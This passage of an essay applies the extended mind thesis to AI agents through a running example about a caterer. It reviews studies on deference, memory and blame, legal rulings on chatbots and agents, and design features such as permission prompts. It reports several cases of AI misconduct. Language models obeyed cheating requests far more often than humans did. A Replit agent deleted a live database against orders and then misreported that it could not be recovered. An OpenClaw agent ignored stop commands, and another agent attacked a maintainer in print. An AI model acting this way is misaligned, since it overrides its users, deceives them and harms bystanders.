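Hidden steering would matter less if people checked what their AI systems told them, and psychologists have tested whether they do. Other researchers have studied whether people remember which ideas came from an AI system, whether they behave differently when a machine acts for them, and whom they blame when it causes harm. Most participants used a chatbot for an hour or two at most, or read a short story about an AI system, so their situation was very different from Dana's.

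### Accepting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI system's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

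Some participants could consult a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, while answering the questions. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not. People with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong.

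The 80% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. Accuracy is a better measure. People without the chatbot got 46% of the questions right, while people who had it got 71% right when it was set to answer correctly and 32% when it was set to answer incorrectly. These averages include questions on which people didn't consult the chatbot, so its effect when they did was presumably larger. People with the chatbot were also more confident (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

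In a second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. They consulted the chatbot about as often as people without a time limit, and followed its wrong answers about as often (72% against 75%). The time limit mainly made everyone less accurate. Without the chatbot, people under time pressure got 33% of questions right. Those who used it at least twice got 71% right when its answers were correct, but only 12% when they were wrong.

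The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether money and feedback would make people more careful. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. Even so, they got only 46% right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% when they had to answer without it. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which helped. Dana gets very little feedback of this kind, since she may find out that a note is wrong only when a customer falls ill.

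Shaw and Nave counted it as surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer, which happened on 73% of the occasions when the chatbot was wrong. But some of these people may have read the explanation, thought about it and found it convincing. That would be poor reasoning rather than uncritical acceptance, and we can't distinguish the two from the matching answers.

Many participants apparently came close to automatic endorsement of a chatbot they had just started using. The chatbot held no notes about their lives, and they lost access to it when the experiment ended. Automatic endorsement therefore seems easy to produce without anything like Otto's relationship with his notebook, and by itself is weak evidence of an extended mind. Shaw and Nave call AI "System 3", alongside Systems 1 and 2, and say that it takes an active part in people's thinking but exists "outside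 the self".

### Would people trust a human adviser as much?

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues object that cognitive surrender is only a new name for deference. A patient who accepts a confident doctor's diagnosis without understanding the reasoning has also adopted someone else's judgement. They predict that Shaw and Nave would have found much the same pattern if a confident human adviser had given the chatbot's answers. Shaw and Nave had no such comparison group, so their experiments cannot test this prediction.

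The prediction is plausible but uncertain, because earlier findings are mixed. Shaw and Nave cite one study in which people often preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's, and another in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. A fair test would give all participants the same chat window and the same answers, but tell half of them that a human expert was typing.

If both groups deferred equally, the result would give no more reason to count a chatbot as part of someone's mind than to count their doctor. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues add that if AI differs from human advisers only in speed, scale or availability, the difference is one of degree. This is a good argument against adding a third system to psychology, but a weaker one against the extended mind thesis, because Clark and Chalmers's criteria are also matters of degree. A doctor whom a patient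 sees twice a year fails the availability criterion, while an agent on the patient's phone may pass it.

### Remembering whose idea it was

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested whether people remember what they got from a chatbot. Their 184 participants thought of five ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For half of the problems they worked alone, and for the other half they copied ideas from a chatbot. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, alone or with the chatbot. About a week later they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether the idea had been their own and whether they had written the sentence alone. The table gives the estimated share of correct answers.

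| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 92% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 38% | 79% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64% | 80% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79% | 89% |

Guessing would have produced about 50%. So participants who took an idea from the chatbot and wrote the sentence themselves usually claimed the idea as their own. They were nearly as confident about this as when they had done everything alone (80 versus 85 out of 100).

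Participants may have guessed the source of an idea from the sentence, rather than absorbing the chatbot's ideas into their own thinking. They saw the sentence again but not the original idea, and 58% of them mentioned writing style as a clue. If a sentence sounded like them, they may have assumed that the idea was theirs too. When the chatbot had helped write the sentence, they also made the opposite mistake and credited it with about a third of the ideas they had thought of alone.

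Zindulka and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made a similar mistake with each other, unknowingly claiming someone else's ideas after brainstorming together. Nobody would say that one person had become part of another's mind. The participants also no longer had the chatbot when they took the memory test, so whatever remained was in their own heads, as with the biased medical diagnoses.

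The experiment bears more clearly on past endorsement, since Dana may not remember which lines in her file she dictated. When the idea and the sentence came from different sources, participants who felt surer about where the idea came from were no more likely to be right. Dana's confidence about who wrote a line could be just as poor a guide, and a log would be much better evidence.

### Feeling that the work is one's own

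People can claim authorship of a piece of work without feeling that it is theirs. In 2024 Draxler and colleagues reported an "AI ghostwriter effect" among people who used an AI system to write postcards. According to *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), participants felt little ownership when the AI wrote the entire message, but they still did not name it as the author. *AnchoredAI* (2025) mentions a follow-up study in which people were more willing to credit a human ghostwriter than an AI one.

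Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues take the ghostwriter effect as direct evidence that AI has become part of how individuals think. The extended mind thesis could explain why people didn't credit the AI, since people don't credit their own memory for helping them write a postcard. But in that case they should have felt that the message was theirs, and they mostly didn't. They more likely saw the AI as a tool, like a spellchecker, which people don't credit either.

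Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) in which 54 people wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or without help. Those who used the language model felt the least ownership of their essays. In the first session, 83% of them could not quote accurately from the essay they had just written. The study is small, and other researchers have published criticisms of its analysis, so Margondai and colleagues treat it as suggestive at most.

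In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own work and one that did not. Only 52 people completed the survey. The researchers recruited many of them through their own professional networks, so the sample is full of well-educated people who use AI heavily. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the general public, but the explanations people gave are interesting.

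Respondents tended to feel ownership when they had led the work, rewritten drafts or rejected bad suggestions, but just approving the AI's work was not enough. One person had reviewed everything but said, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Another did not understand much of the AI's code and did not "even feel responsible for it". Not feeling responsible is no excuse, and someone who deploys code they don't understand may be more to blame if it fails.

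In the survey, 42% of respondents said they could "definitely" have done the task that felt like theirs without AI, compared with 63% for the task that did not feel like theirs. Some of the work that people felt most strongly was theirs would have been impossible without AI. For example, two respondents had longed to make illustrated books but could not draw.

These two depended on AI for the pictures, so one could call the AI an extender in Hernández-Orallo and Vold's sense. But Wei and colleagues compare the AI in such projects to a hired illustrator or a junior teammate, and one respondent felt like someone directing a human paralegal. People can feel that a work is theirs without thinking that a collaborator is part of their mind, as a film director can with a camera operator.

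### Honesty when a machine does the reporting

People may also behave differently when a machine acts for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which lying pays. Participants saw ten die rolls and reported the numbers, earning one cent for a reported 1, two for a 2, and so on up to six. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple computer program do it. The table shows the proportion who were completely honest.

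| How the participant reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers personally | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose a set of honest or dishonest examples to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, the researchers gave some participants the choice of using a program. About half chose to use it, and those who did were about as dishonest as the people in the first study who had to use one.

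Köbis and colleagues think a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without having to spell it out. Part of the drop in honesty may come from how they measured it, since they counted any dial setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. But their main results were the same when they looked at the size of the reported numbers instead.

The evidence that the machine itself makes people dishonest is weaker. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two. In a fourth study, participants' earnings were taxed and the tax went to the Red Cross. People wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%, a small difference. No participants set a profit dial for a human assistant, so people might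 be just as dishonest when they give a human equally vague orders.

The human and AI assistants differed far more. Humans carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing. The language models carried out about 60% in the tax study and 95% in the die study. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents. Still, a human assistant can stop a dishonest employer by refusing out of conscience, and replacing that assistant with an obedient agent removes this protection.

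Participants were much less honest when they used the program than when they didn't, perhaps because delegating put some distance between them and the lie. If the program were part of their minds, one might expect them to be equally honest either way. This is only weak evidence against the extended mind, because people can also distance themselves from their own thoughts, for instance by avoiding a question whose answer they would rather not know.

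The experiments are more informative about blame. Someone who turns the dial to "maximize profit" can foresee that the program will misport some rolls, even without knowing which ones. Similarly, if Dana had told her agent to confirm as many bookings as possible, she could hardly excuse herself by saying she didn't know the details, because she would have chosen an instruction that made mistakes more likely.

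### Whom people blame

In one experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money. The system hacked into bank accounts, which the user had not suggested. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45. A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself.

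| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Participants blamed the user much less when the AI had chosen the method. But they blamed the user just as much when the AI had also chosen the goal, although it is hard to see what the user had done wrong in that case, apart from using the system. In further experiments, participants saw the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause when the story included the developer. When the human and the AI swapped roles, participants still judged the human to be the greater cause, even when both had done the same thing.

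A court can't order an AI system to pay damages, so a jury has to divide the fault among people and companies. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories about accidental harm, including lost data and a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. After learning how the law defines fault, participants divided it among the victim, the user, the company that provided the AI system, and the system itself. About 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI system.

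The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again without it. Participants often moved some of the AI's share to the user or the victim, rather than all of it to the company. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases in which someone had blamed the AI, depending on how it is calculated. The range is too wide to say how common this is, but the shift matters for Dana's customer, because a juror who had first blamed the agent might decide that the customer should have mentioned the allergy again when booking.

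Under contributory negligence, a rule that some American states still use, victims get nothing if they are even slightly at fault. Nguyen and colleagues taught some participants this rule or a similar one, and showed them what the percentages of fault they assigned would mean in money. Participants rarely changed their answers, and those who did gave reasons other than the rule or the money.

The two papers seem to disagree about how readily people blame AI, but participants in the first judged blame in general for a deliberate crime, while those in Nguyen and colleagues' study judged legal fault for accidents, after some training in what legal fault means. Participants in both treated the AI as a separate party, but the researchers had listed it as one. None of the stories I have described from these papers involved someone who had used an AI system as their memory for years, so the results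 don't show whether people would blame such a person the way they would blame someone who forgot.

A more direct test would ask people to judge several versions of Dana's dinner. In one she misremembers the allergy, in another she copies it wrongly into a notebook, in a third her agent merges the two records, and in a fourth a human assistant merges them. If people judged the agent's mistake like a lapse of memory, they would be treating the agent as part of her, at least when assigning blame. If they judged it like the assistant's mistake, they would be treating the agent as something she employs.

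### Do people think a device can be part of someone's mind?

*Genişletilmiş Zihin Kuramı Üzerine* (Yüksel, 2025), a paper on the theory of the extended mind, recommends using experimental philosophy, which studies ordinary people's intuitions about philosophical questions. Researchers could ask people whether they think a notebook or a mobile phone can be part of someone's thinking. The paper is theoretical and doesn't report such a survey.

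A survey's wording would matter a lot, because many people might say "my phone is part of my mind" in the same spirit as "my garden is part of me". A better survey would describe Otto and ask whether he already believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened his notebook. Nguyen and colleagues asked a different question, which was how much agency and experience participants saw in the AI systems they use. People can think that an AI has a mind of its own without thinking that it is part of theirs.

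Even a large majority in a survey would not settle the philosophical dispute. It would matter somewhat to Clark and Chalmers, who argue partly from how we ordinarily explain what people do, but less to Rupert, who thinks the science of memory should decide. His view could be right even if most people disagreed with it.

### Reliance, ownership and incorporation

Reliance, a feeling of ownership, and being part of someone's mind are three separate things. A pilot landing in fog relies heavily on the air traffic controller, but the controller is not part of the pilot's mind. A gardener may feel strong ownership of a garden without it being part of their mind. An unwelcome thought is part of a person's mind even if it feels foreign to them. A feeling of ownership is not among the four criteria, and Otto's notebook could meet all of them even if he disliked it.

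Researchers would have to study long-term users to find out whether an agent can become part of its user's memory. None of the experiments above did this. Shaw and Nave call for studies of repeated use, and suggest that an AI system's memory of its user may change how trust develops. Such a study could follow new users of persistent agents for a year and compare them with people who have a human assistant. With the participants' permission, the researchers could occasionally change a harmless note, such as the colour of the napkins for a party. They would record whether the user acted on the note, whether they noticed the change, and whether they later said "I thought they were blue" or "my agent told me they were blue".

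Cases in which a note surprised the user would be the most informative. If long-term users treated such a note the way they treat a surprising memory of their own, the extended mind thesis would have much better evidence than it has now, although its critics could still say that these people had learned to trust a very good tool. If users still treated the notes as messages from an assistant after a year, it would be hard to argue that the notes had become part of their memory.

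## Incidents and legal decisions on who must answer

When a chatbot misinforms a customer or a lawyer files invented citations, a judge has to decide who pays or who faces discipline, and can't wait for a year-long study of how people treat their agents' notes. The judge usually has to apply older law that was not written for AI.

### The airline's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrongly said that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. A page that the chatbot linked to gave the correct rule. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt filed a small claim in British Columbia.

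In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had a duty to its customer to take reasonable care to be accurate and had not done so.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", though the airline had not used those words. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the company's website.

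The airline also pointed out that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the other page. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, so it was reasonable for Moffatt to accept the answer.

Sookman (2024) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, and the chatbot belonged to the company, not to the person who relied on it. That should give Dana little comfort, because her agent told a customer that a menu was fine, which puts the customer in Moffatt's position and Dana in Air Canada's.

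### Lawyers who did not check

Courts have been much less forgiving of lawyers who trust AI. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, decided in September 2025, a California appeals court fined the lawyer Amir Mostafavi $10,000 over an opening brief in which 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases were invented. Mostafavi had written a draft, used ChatGPT to improve it, checked the result for errors with other AI tools, and filed it without reading it through. He told the court he hadn't known that such programs make up sources.

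This case is quite close to Dana's, because software rewrote a text that a person had started, and the person relied on the new version without reading it. The court did not excuse Mostafavi for his ignorance and held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file, wherever it came from. But it refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees, partly because the other side had not noticed the invented cases either.

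Two months earlier, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not working. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. One of them had added false citations from ChatGPT to the filings. The other two had let their names go on the filings without checking the citations. The judge did not punish their firm, which had taken reasonable steps to prevent such errors.

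By spring 2026, a public list kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin included more than a thousand cases worldwide in which someone had submitted AI-invented material to a court. Lawyers usually argue that they did not know the material was invented, and this defence usually fails because checking is part of their job. A lawyer who misremembered a case and cited it from memory would have broken the same duty, so the law here follows something like the parity principle without relying on any theory of the mind.

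### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet is a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, with an optional assistant that can find and buy things for its user. Amazon did not want the assistant in its store. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately preventing it from identifying the assistant, and it sued Perplexity in November. Its main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the principal American law against hacking.

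Users of Perplexity's Comet browser had asked its assistant to use their Amazon accounts, so the dispute was about whether an agent with its user's permission also needs the store's permission. In March 2026 a district judge held that it probably does, and barred Comet from the password-protected parts of Amazon. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* notes that the judge also ordered Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained from those parts of the site.

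On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person.
2. The assistant is a tool and not a person, however advanced it is.
3. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.
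4. So the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help, and Perplexity does not.

The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary people who use such a browser.

In step 4, the court treated what the agent did as the user's own visit, but this does not show that the agent is part of the user's mind. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post on the technology blog *Educated Guesswork*, goes further than the court and describes an agent that shares its user's passwords and cookies (the small files by which a website recognises a returning visitor) as "basically the user". That describes only what the website can detect. A husband who logs in with his wife's password also looks like his wife to Amazon, but that doesn't mean they share a mind.

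The court's reasoning also depends on which computer the agent connects from. Ropes & Gray warn that the result might be different if an agent contacted the shop directly from its maker's servers. OpenAI's dots have their own cloud computers, so a court might treat a dot differently from Comet even if users relied on both in the same way. Clark and Chalmers's criteria don't take into account where an agent connects from.

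In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomes the ruling but stresses that it is narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, such as tort law, which covers negligence. According to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), a software industry group complained that this leaves "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator has to answer for it. The group thought the judges had overlooked evidence of how much control Perplexity has over the assistant.

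In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves users. If Perplexity's customers are visiting Amazon, rather than Perplexity itself, Amazon can still hold them to its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the Ninth Circuit turned down Amazon's request for a further hearing. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, which accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and, in line with Goldman's point, relies more on contract law.

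Amazon had also just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent breaks conditions "to which our customers have agreed". A contract claim can succeed even where a hacking claim has failed. LinkedIn lost to the data company hiQ under the same Act in 2022, but later that year won $500,000 from hiQ for breaching LinkedIn's user agreement.

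The August ruling dealt only with a temporary ban, so it did not decide the whole case. Neither side's argument depended on the agent being part of anyone's mind. Perplexity only had to claim that its customers were using a tool.

### Three agents that went too far

Most mistakes by AI agents never reach court. Three well-known incidents from 2025 and 2026 ended with an apology, a confession and an anonymous statement.

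In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he found that he could. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered a refund and said the company would separate test databases from live ones. Lemkin had chosen to give the agent access, but Replit had built a system in which one wrong command could delete a live database, and the company took responsibility.

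In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, had an OpenClaw agent go through her email. She had told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval. It began deleting messages anyway, ignored the orders to stop that she sent from her phone, and continued until she ran to the computer and shut it down. She said the inbox was so large that the software compressed the agent's earlier conversation and lost her instruction to wait. She called it a rookie mistake, because she had come to trust the agent after it behaved well on a small test inbox.

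Yue's instruction that she wanted to approve deletions disappeared from the agent's working record. If that record had been part of her mind, she would have forgotten for a few minutes that she wanted this. She clearly hadn't forgotten, because she was typing "stop" at the time.

That same month, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting library Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from the third agent, an OpenClaw agent. The agent responded by posting an article that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice. Its operator later came forward anonymously and claimed neither to have ordered the attack nor to have read the article before it appeared. If that is true, the operator resembles Dana, who had not read the confirmation either. Unlike Dana's customer, who knows whom to complain to, Shambaugh did not know whose agent it was.

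All three users said the agent had gone against their instructions or acted without any. Yue accepted blame for trusting a tool too much.

### The rules on contracts and harm

If Dana and her supplier were in the United States, the supplier could rely on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can make a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or what the terms were. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, which applies only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

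Dana could use that condition to contest the two-year vegetable contract. The drafters' official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool and hold its user responsible for the results. But the drafters had in mind programs that follow fixed instructions. They foresaw that later ones might have "the ability to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt. Dana could also argue mistake if the supplier knew, or had good reason to know, that the acceptance was an error. She would almost certainly have to pay the small delivery charge.

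Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that is alleged to have caused harm may not argue that the system did so autonomously. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* describes how the law might treat agents first as artefacts, then like minors and eventually as responsible individuals. The most obvious way for a company to use such a change would be to blame the agent for acting on its own, and AB 316 rules out that defence.

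AB 316 does not make anyone liable, though. The injured person still has to prove negligence or some other ground for liability, and defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was at fault. If Dana and the company had both taken all reasonable care, the law would not help her customer. It rules out the argument that the agent is a second mind, but the company could still blame Dana by arguing that the agent was an extension of her.

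The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable when a defect in their product injures someone, even if nobody was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that run online. Manufacturers are also liable for defects caused by a later update, or by the lack of one, while the product is still under their control. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale when they decide whether it is defective. If the technology is too complex for the victim to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury, a court can presume it under certain conditions.

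Dana's customer could use these rules against the company if the dinner took place in the EU under the new law. The company might answer that "no nut allergy" is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. The customer would do better to argue that the program that merged the two records was defective. Dana's failure to check would not reduce what the company owes the customer, although national law might let the company recover some of the money from her. Lemkin would have a weaker claim, because the directive covers the loss of private data but not of data used for work.

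The directive also prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to escape its liability to the person who was hurt, and the allergic customer had never agreed to any terms. This limits the argument in *Legal Responsibilities* that users who accept a provider's terms take on the responsibility for safe use, apart from serious bugs, even if they agreed long ago and with "half a thought".

### What "tool" settles

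Judges have repeatedly called AI systems tools or parts of something else, but this label has had opposite effects on liability. It made Air Canada liable in Moffatt's case because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website, but it protected Perplexity because the customer was using the tool. The label therefore does little to settle liability until a court has decided who was using the tool and for what, which depends mostly on who set it up, who gave the instruction and whose name was on the result.

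Goldman compares the Amazon dispute to an earlier one over remote video recorders. A cable company kept the recordings on its own machines, but the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. This reasoning works well when the user triggers the action, but Dana pressed nothing before the agent confirmed the dinner. Courts have said very little about agents that start work by themselves. Ropes & Gray expects that the analysis may shift as agents need less direction from users.

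These cases are limited evidence for a general rule. Lawyers are over-represented because judges and opponents look up their citations, whereas nobody routinely checks a caterer's customer notes. Companies settle many claims privately, and most people would not sue over a lost afternoon. Lemkin, Yue and Shambaugh could all reach a large audience with their accounts, and much of what is known about those incidents comes from the people involved. The tribunal in Moffatt's case and the Ninth Circuit dealt with systems that answered a question or carried out a request, and neither had to consider someone who had relied for years on an agent's memory.

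### Would a court ever need to know where the mind ends?

None of the decisions above depended on whether an AI agent was part of a person's mind. The law can bind people to terms they never saw and treat a firm as having received a letter nobody opened, so courts rarely need to establish what anyone believed.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what a company knew about trades its program had made without human involvement. During a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and intended, from the writing of the program up to the trades, and found that he had not set out to exploit such a mistake.

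So the court looked to the knowledge of the person who had decided in advance what the program would do. This method works badly for an agent built on a language model, because neither its engineers nor Dana decided in advance how it would answer the supplier.

Two American rulings of February 2026 involved people who had used a chatbot to think through their own legal cases. In New York, Judge Jed Rakoff held that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not confidential legal communications, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and its maker's terms allowed disclosure. In Michigan, a magistrate judge refused to make a woman who was representing herself hand over her work with ChatGPT, reasoning that such programs are tools, not persons, so using one is not like showing your notes to an opponent. The rulings depended on who had directed the work and what the user could expect to stay private,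 rather than on whether a chatbot is an outsider or part of the user's own thinking.

American criminal law already distinguishes between what people remember and what they have written down, which is close to the distinction philosophers argue about. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government cannot force suspects to reveal the contents of their minds in testimony against themselves. Since *Fisher v. United States* (1976), that protection has generally not covered what is written in papers a person chose to create. The police could therefore get a warrant and read Otto's notebook, but they could not make Inga recite what she remembers. If Otto's lawyer argued that the notebook is his memory, a court would have to decide whether the amendment protects memory itself or only protects people from being forced to speak. On the second reading, which is closer to how courts have understood it, the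 notebook would be unprotected even if Clark and Chalmers are right that it is part of Otto's mind.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act sometimes lets a person cancel an order made by mistake while dealing with another party's program, such as an order for 100 sacks of flour instead of 10, if the program gave them no chance to correct the mistake. The error must be "made by the individual". Suppose Dana's agent mistakenly orders the 100 sacks from a mill's automated system. If the agent is only a tool or a representative, the error is arguably not Dana's own, and she can't use the rule. She may be able to use it if the agent is part of her.

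To decide that, a court would first have to settle whether "individual" in this law can include anything beyond a human being. It would probably look at the purpose of the rule, which is to protect people from slips of the finger, and stop there. If it went further, it would need evidence about who wrote the note behind the order, whether Dana had accepted it, how she normally used such notes, and whether the company had changed it since. It would also have to apply its answer consistently. If Dana claimed the agent's slip as her own to avoid paying for the flour, she could hardly deny knowing about a customer's allergy recorded in the same agent's file.

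## Design features that keep an agent separate from its user

A court could judge Dana's file much more easily if the agent had recorded who wrote each note and whether she had accepted it. Designers can build in such records, and they can also make it harder for users to treat an agent's memory as their own.

Designers can find suitable features by asking what would make an agent fail each of the four criteria. If Dana has to confirm a note, or give her own answer before she sees it, she no longer accepts it automatically. If she works without the agent every Monday, the agent is less constantly available. Making the notes harder to reach would also work, but it would only make the agent worse.

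Past endorsement differs from the other criteria because most of an agent's notes already fail it. Labels and a review queue would show Dana which notes fail. But once she reads and accepts a note, it meets the criterion, so a feature meant to keep her separate from the agent can make some of its notes better candidates for her own beliefs.

Other features address issues the criteria leave out. A separate name, a log and limited permissions make it easier to tell whether Dana or the agent did something, and an export feature lets her leave the service without losing her records.

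| Feature | What it would have changed for Dana | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before sending | She could have stopped the menu, if the prompt had mentioned the merged record | An interruption for every email, and she may stop reading them |
| Stated uncertainty | The agent might have flagged the merge as doubtful | False alarms about harmless merges |
| User answers first | She might have remembered the allergy before seeing the note | Time, and it achieves nothing for customers she has forgotten |
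| Notes labelled by source | "Merged by software" would have warned her, if she had opened the file | A more cluttered file |
| Review queue | She would have seen the merged record before the dinner | Some minutes every week |
| User's notes kept apart | Any allergy she had recorded herself would have survived the tidying | Duplicate and conflicting notes |
| Distinct name | The customer would have known that software confirmed the menu | Some customers may like the service less |
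| Log of decisions | Nothing at the dinner, but it would show afterwards what went wrong | Less privacy for Dana and her customers |
| Limited permissions | The agent could not have accepted a two-year contract | Some business waits until she is free |
| Export | Nothing at the dinner, but she could change services after it | Little for her, some work for the company |
| Periods without the agent | She might have read the customer's original message herself | Hours of work, and slower replies |

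### Why people click through

The simplest of these features is to make the agent ask permission before it acts, but people soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

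Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. But the company's figures from ordinary use are consistent with them. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which may be reasonable if nearly all of the prompts are harmless. They reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents, however, so they can evidently be critical when a question is rare and worth reading.

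*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends an extra click or a disclaimer to slow people down at critical decision points. That may work if there are few such points. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. Weak review by the user played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

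This also makes automatic endorsement harder to recognise. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to get on with work rather than from growing trust. Someone who clicks "allow" for the fiftieth time may not believe the agent is right.

The paper suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings when it can't. Dana could then quickly approve an order of napkins but stop to check a menu for an allergic guest. An automated check that compared the menu with the customer's original message would probably have saved the dinner too. But it would not have separated Dana from the agent, because she would have had even less reason to think about the agent.

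### What a prompt should show

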